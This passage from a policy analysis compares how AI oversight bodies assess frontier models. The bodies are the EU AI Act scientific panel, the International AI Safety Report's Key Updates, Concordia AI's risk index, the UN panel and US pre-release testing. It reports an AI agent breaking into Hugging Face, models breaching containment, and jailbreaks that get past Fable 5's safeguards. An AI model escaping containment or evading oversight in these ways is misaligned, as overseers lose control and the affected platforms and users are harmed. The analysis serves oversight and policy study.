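As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's 25 November account of the panel's work, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention one. But the panel could have issued an alert privately, because the rules do not require anyone to announce it.

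The panel had an early occasion to use its power. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares reported that an association of small technology companies had complained about Europe's "silence" in response. The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, almost ten weeks after it gained the power to issue alerts. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

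The AI Office could send these requests without an alert, so the panel could influence an investigation without a formal vote. But when the panel first met in person on 23 November, it was still deciding the scope of its initial work on cyber, biological and other risks, and was not yet ready to judge a new model within days.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* summarises a broader view from a commentator named Farrell, who argues that the Act addresses systemic risks throughout a model's life, including early training. On that view, the AI Office could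 have sought some oversight of Claude Mythos Preview if Anthropic planned to release it in the EU. If the exclusion does apply to escaped models, the panel may have to wait until release to issue an alert, which for an open-weight model would be too late to stop anyone from downloading it.

### Evidence the panel cannot collect itself

The panel must ask the AI Office for a developer's data because it cannot demand the data itself. A member officially appointed as rapporteur for the task makes the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must support it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the data and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to accept or refuse. If it accepts, the Commission can require the developer to answer.

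If the Office takes the full two weeks over a data request and another two over the resulting alert, the process takes four weeks, plus the developer's time to reply and the panel's time to vote. An alert based on public evidence doesn't need a data request, so the procedure is much faster for open-weight models, which members can test themselves, than for closed models whose most important test results are private.

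When data do arrive, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see them. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from experts who had not seen the confidential evidence. They would have to trust three colleagues, much as the public has to trust evaluators who work under non-disclosure agreements. The Commission kept the references to trade secrets in the rules on data requests, although ICCL had proposed deleting them because panel members are already bound to professional secrecy.

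Three members can also ask for a hearing with companies, researchers or others. The AI Office has its own evidence too. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models could evade human oversight.

### Should the panel publish its alerts?

The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Alerts are not on the list of documents it must publish. The rules do not clearly forbid publishing them, but they give the public no right to see them.

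The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts, without details identifying the model or its developer, along with a summary of what the AI Office decided in each case. It argued that other researchers could then check the panel's reasoning and build on it, that developers and the public could see that the panel was not acting arbitrarily, and that businesses using a model could prepare for its classification. ICCL also wanted the Office to publish its decisions and reasons. The final rules include the deadlines ICCL had asked for, but not the publication either group wanted.

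There are good reasons for secrecy too. The Commission justified the majority vote by pointing to an alert's "possible implications" for the developer. An alert requires only a suspicion, so some alerts will be wrong, and an innocent company could lose customers if a wrong one were public. Criminals could also learn from a public alert which model to try. Experts who knew their vote would make headlines might wait for stronger evidence, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

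Leaving out the model's name would have limited benefit. Only a few companies make frontier models, and an alert about "an open-weight model released in July that can attack small company networks" would have identified Kimi K3 to anyone who followed the news. A hospital reading an alert that didn't name the model, however, could not be certain whether it was using that model.

The best policy probably depends on how the developer has released the model. If the developer still controls a closed model, a private alert gives the AI Office two weeks to act, and the public loses little by waiting. After an open-weight release, a private letter to the developer achieves little, but defenders can use a public warning that names the model.

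### The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates

The first *International AI Safety Report* was already partly out of date when it came out in January 2025. It included evidence only up to 5 December 2024. Fifteen days after that cutoff, OpenAI announced much better results from its o3 model, which Bengio could only mention in a separate note. He later wrote that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, and the team began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions.

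The first Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025, eight and a half months after the report. The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed six weeks later. The next full report came out in February 2026.

The October update revised the explanation for why models were improving, attributing recent gains largely to training models to reason step by step and letting them use more computing power on each answer, and less to making them bigger. It also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had done this for Claude Opus 4 in May, almost five months earlier. The November update reported that the number of developers with published safety frameworks had more than doubled, but that skilled attackers could still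 often get past safeguards.

Key Updates can correct a general belief, for example that progress depends mainly on model size. They come out too slowly to guide a decision about a particular model in its first week, and they review existing research instead of testing models.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a platform in November 2025 that regularly tests models and publishes the results. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, the latter based on behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. Concordia combines the two into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

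The simplest formula that behaves this way is

risk = *C* × (1 − *S*)

where *C* is the capability score and *S* the safety score, both from 0 to 1. A strong model with *C* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.9 would have a risk of 0.08. A weaker model with *C* = 0.4 and *S* = 0.5 would have a risk of 0.20, so the formula would rank the weaker model as more dangerous. This can be reasonable if people can use both models only through their developers' services.

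An index like this assumes that the safeguards stay in place. If both models had open weights and users removed the safeguards, *S* would fall to zero for both. Their risks would then be 0.8 and 0.4, reversing the ranking. For open-weight models, an index should therefore give the safety score much less weight, or at least appear next to the capability score.

A safety score also depends on how hard the tester tries to get past the safeguards. Suppose *S* = 0.9 means a model refuses nine dangerous requests in ten. An attacker who made ten independent attempts would get at least one answer 65% of the time. For that attacker, *S* would effectively be 0.35, and the strong model's risk would be 0.52 instead of 0.08.

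Multiplying the scores also assumes that greater safety offsets greater capability at a fixed rate. A model with *C* = 0.2 and no safeguards gets the same risk score, 0.20, as one with *C* = 1 and *S* = 0.8. But the first may be unable to help with any serious attack, while the second could help with the worst ones whenever its safeguards failed. The index is useful for deciding which models to examine next, but like any test score, it does not estimate expected harm.

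### The UN panel

The United Nations General Assembly established its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. Its mandate calls for a yearly summary report and lets the chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The mandate does not require the panel to assess new models or to respond to an event by any deadline.

In practice the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has moved faster than this timetable. On 21 September 2026, about two months after the first reports of the Hugging Face break-in, it released a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Releasing it as an "advance unedited version" let the panel publish in time for a meeting of world leaders. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not prove that people could keep control of more capable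 agents. It distinguished what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

### Speed, independence, access and revision

| Body | Speed so far | Independence | Access to evidence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | No public alert; AI Office must decide within two weeks | Members may not work for developers; the Commission selects them | Company data only through the AI Office | May correct or withdraw an alert, but need not review it |
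| Key Updates | Eight and a half months after the first report, then six weeks | Independent experts, with government backing | Mainly published research | New reports on the whole field |
| Concordia AI | Regular rounds of testing | Chooses its own tests and formula | Tests models it can obtain | New scores in later rounds |
| UN panel | About two months after an incident | Experts serve in a personal capacity | Mainly existing research | Yearly report |

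Concordia's design is the quickest for testing a newly released model because it doesn't require a vote or a request to a regulator. However, Concordia cannot make a developer or a government respond. The EU panel can oblige the AI Office to make a decision, but it needs 31 votes and may need data that only the Office can obtain.

The bodies are also less independent of one another than they look. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one, so the same warning from all three would not be three separate confirmations.

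None of these designs requires a panel to revisit a particular model after a set time. The EU panel can add more specific alert procedures to its rules if the secretariat agrees. For example, these could require it to review every alert after 90 days and whenever the developer releases a further-trained version of the model.

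## Access to unreleased models and the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The EU's panel can only ask regulators to look at a model. The US government can already keep one off the market, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner, who works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a "de facto" licensing system. No law requires a licence, but developers have waited for approval under criteria that officials have not published.

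On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary programme to examine models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic began restoring them on 1 July.

### What the government cited

Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that, in Anthropic's view, made it suitable for the public. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before the order, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

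The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time and reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, call the order the first American use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips.

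The government has published very little of its account of events. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

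The Atlantic Council traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had found such a bypass, but accounts of the bypass differ. Anthropic understood it as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that the researchers pointed the model at websites and got information about their weaknesses. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another explanation for the order, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of one of its models with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If so, the order had little to do with how well the safeguards worked.

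### Who had tested the models

The US government had helped test Fable 5 before launch. Anthropic wrote that government testers, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities.

This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but one could still exist. If testers spent 3,000 hours and found none, and the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, the data are compatible at the 95% level with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. At that upper rate, 10,000 users trying for an hour each would find about ten. The real number would probably be lower because most users are less skilled than professional testers, but Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

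The bypass that prompted the order was a narrow one, according to Anthropic, and every model on the market has narrow ones. The company argued that withdrawing models on this basis would halt nearly all new releases. Bayes' rule shows what is right about the argument. For a piece of evidence *E*,

odds of danger after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* | dangerous) / P(*E* | acceptable)

If testers can find a narrow bypass in any model, the probability of finding one is close to 1 whether the model is dangerous or acceptable, so finding one does not change the odds that the model is dangerous. The narrow bypass in Fable 5 should therefore not have alarmed anyone by itself.

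Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the bypass in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could identify them without any bypass. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that such information helps defenders far more than attackers.

But the demonstration gives only a lower bound on what the bypass makes possible. A method that makes a model find easy flaws might also make it exploit hard ones, and Mythos-class models were better at exploiting hard flaws than any model available to the public. Testers could have checked by running Fable 5 with the bypass, Mythos 5 without safeguards, and GPT-5.5 on the same graded set of flaws. A score no higher than GPT-5.5's would have meant that the bypass added little to what attackers already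 had, while a score close to Mythos 5's would have justified prompt action. Anthropic wrote that the bypasses it had seen gave no "Mythos-specific uplift", but its statement contains no scores, and the government has not published any.

### Nineteen days

On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. It lifted the remaining controls four days later. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the risks. The company had agreed to look for security problems in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that Lutnick also reserved the right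 to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

These are commitments about future conduct. As reported, they include neither a fix for the bypass nor a new test result, so a reader cannot tell whether Fable 5 became safer in those 19 days, whether officials decided they had overestimated the danger, or whether officials had wanted these promises all along. These explanations have very different implications for the next model.

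| Question | What is public | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Commerce act? | Reports of a way past Fable 5's safeguards | The evidence, and how officials judged its severity |
| Who had tested the models? | US government, AISI, private groups, Anthropic | Which US agency took part, and its results |
| What changed by 1 July? | Anthropic's commitments | Any repair to the safeguards, and any retest |
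| What could bring the controls back? | Broken commitments or changed circumstances | The level of danger that would justify them |

The Atlantic Council notes that the Commerce Department explains many export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The department negotiated this agreement privately, so other developers must guess what it would require of them.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Critics also had reason to question the motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two were still in court. Conner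 concedes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Critics can show that the process was poor, but without the evidence they can't establish whether the decision itself was wrong.

### The voluntary framework and CAISI's agreements

The executive order directed agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework under which developers could give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to RUSI, the government would get an exclusive preview of models above a classified threshold, before any other trusted partner. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner said it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read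 it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

The government already tested models before release through CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had provided models for this testing since 2024, and many of the other leading companies agreed to do so in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies give CAISI access to models with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new law, and the framework as written is close to it. The institute feared that any compulsory checkpoint would later become a political tool.

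OpenAI's experience suggests that the practice was not fully voluntary. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. He did not object to extensive testing, but disliked "the government picking the customers". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Lutnick had similarly written that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

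Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have required permits because it invoked no existing statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked such a requirement. Export controls are authorized by statute, so the Commerce Department could achieve much the same result without a permit system. The two releases give any developer a strong reason to ask about approval, although they do not establish that every frontier model needs it.

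### What 30 days allow

Thirty days is enough for most computer-based testing, since CAISI completed its full assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. Evaluators could use the remaining time to attack the safeguards.

An uplift study does not fit in the access period before release, because the laboratory work alone can take eight weeks, as it did in the 2025 biology trial. A leaked draft of the executive order reportedly allowed 90 days, which would have been long enough for the laboratory work if the researchers had already recruited their participants. No amount of testing before release can show what large numbers of users will do with a model. The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards began within three days of launch, even though the model had been through weeks of testing.

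The 30 days also start when the developer hands over a version of the model, even if it isn't final. If the developer continues training and delivers the final version ten days before launch, testers have ten days with the model that the public will use. AISI's first results for Mythos Preview described an outdated version for this reason.

Tech Policy Press recommends treating any threshold for the computing power used in training as a first screen when deciding which models to test, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for substantial changes after training. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers can change what a model can do through later training that adds little to the total. Checks for such changes are meant to catch models like Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, whose score for exploiting software flaws more than doubled with further training.

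But the framework would not have covered K3.1 Pro. It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), which quotes the consultant Joseph Hoefer saying it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". A voluntary American programme also has little power over a Beijing company. The framework therefore gives the most time to closed models, which a developer can withdraw after a mistake, and none to open models, whose release nobody can undo. War on the Rocks adds that unpredictable pauses may push customers towards Chinese models. It concludes that the voluntary approach is failing and that the United States needs the kind of mandatory body the order ruled out.

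### AISI's missing tests

AISI helped test Fable 5 before its June launch, but in September it had no access to Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model. The White House had reportedly asked companies to hold back other models until US officials had reviewed them. AISI's access to the latest models was confirmed in October. The terms of the US framework are secret, so it is unclear whether the framework caused the gap in access.

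A second government evaluator is valuable because it makes different mistakes. If CAISI and AISI would each miss a particular dangerous ability 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 9% of the time. The actual benefit is smaller because they share some methods, as they did for Kimi K3. But AISI has its own cyber ranges and a long series of results on them, and any model it cannot test leaves a gap in that series. If AISI regains access a month after release, it can fill the gap, but too late to inform a decision about the launch.

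AISI also lost evidence for a reason unrelated to access. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in August and had resumed most of its testing by October. Such a pause is easy to defend, since an evaluator that cannot contain a model during a simulated attack may cause the harm it is trying to measure. But models released during the pause may lack results for the abilities that worry people most. An assessment should mark these results as missing and give the reason, much as UKHSA wrote "insufficient data" for Omicron's severity.

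### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

Even an evaluator with excellent access may not be able to show readers what it saw. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for risk because it leaves less time to test each model and prepare for the next. METR saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews.

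METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. A narrower calculation, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, gave an acceleration of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because people answer such polls quickly and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

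METR warned that the index may exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no clear obstacle to this in the next 12 months, though its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The full version was about 100 pages long, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under the agreement, METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published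 a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

This is better than disclosing nothing, and readers can repeat a calculation from published scores. But they still cannot check the main conclusion, because it depends on how METR interpreted data they cannot see. METR acknowledged that much of this data had several plausible interpretations.

### A threshold that Anthropic had perhaps already crossed

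Anthropic had published its own assessment in August, and METR compared the public version with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

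The public sentence may have been accurate, depending partly on whether it referred to AI's own contribution or the overall rate. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which makes AI's own factor about 1.7. It is less clear whether the overall rate is above two. If we treat the error in METR's 1.9 estimate as normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is 37% if the distribution is centred on the estimate and 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval. The public version omitted how close the figure was to two, which readers needed to know.

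Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research that applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

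The timing of the decision suggests that outside review can matter even when the public sees little of it. However, the decision does not confirm METR's reading of July, because Anthropic relied on expectations it formed later. It is also not independent evidence, since both organisations drew on the same internal data.

### Confidential and shared evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so worsen the risk that METR was worried about. This is a serious argument because the evidence is also a set of useful instructions, as it is with a working jailbreak or a private benchmark. Companies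 would also show evaluators much less if they expected all of it to become public.

Anthropic itself decided what was too dangerous to publish, and McCandlish acknowledged that commercial sensitivity was a second reason for withholding material. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An outsider cannot tell which redactions prevented harm and which protected the business. A body with no stake in the company, such as a court or a government evaluator, could address this by reading the full report and ruling on disputed redactions. Thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence.

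Secrecy about conclusions is much harder to justify than secrecy about methods. Without revealing the bypass, the government could have stated in June what it believed Fable 5 could do, who had checked this, how confident it was and what Anthropic had to change. Other evaluators could then have tested the claim independently, and hospitals, firms and foreign governments would have known whether they had reason to worry. The Commerce Department made no public claim specific enough to test, whereas METR published an estimate, a range and an account of what was missing, so later evidence can prove it wrong.

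The need for secrecy can also end. Software security researchers commonly withhold the details of a flaw until the owner has had time to fix it, then publish them. Once Anthropic has blocked a bypass, attackers can do little with its details, but publishing them would considerably help anyone judging whether the June order was proportionate. Evidence about how to speed up AI research stays sensitive for longer, but a method that gives one company a lead in 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. METR's agreement would be stronger if it set a date on which Anthropic had to publish each redacted passage or explain why it still could not.
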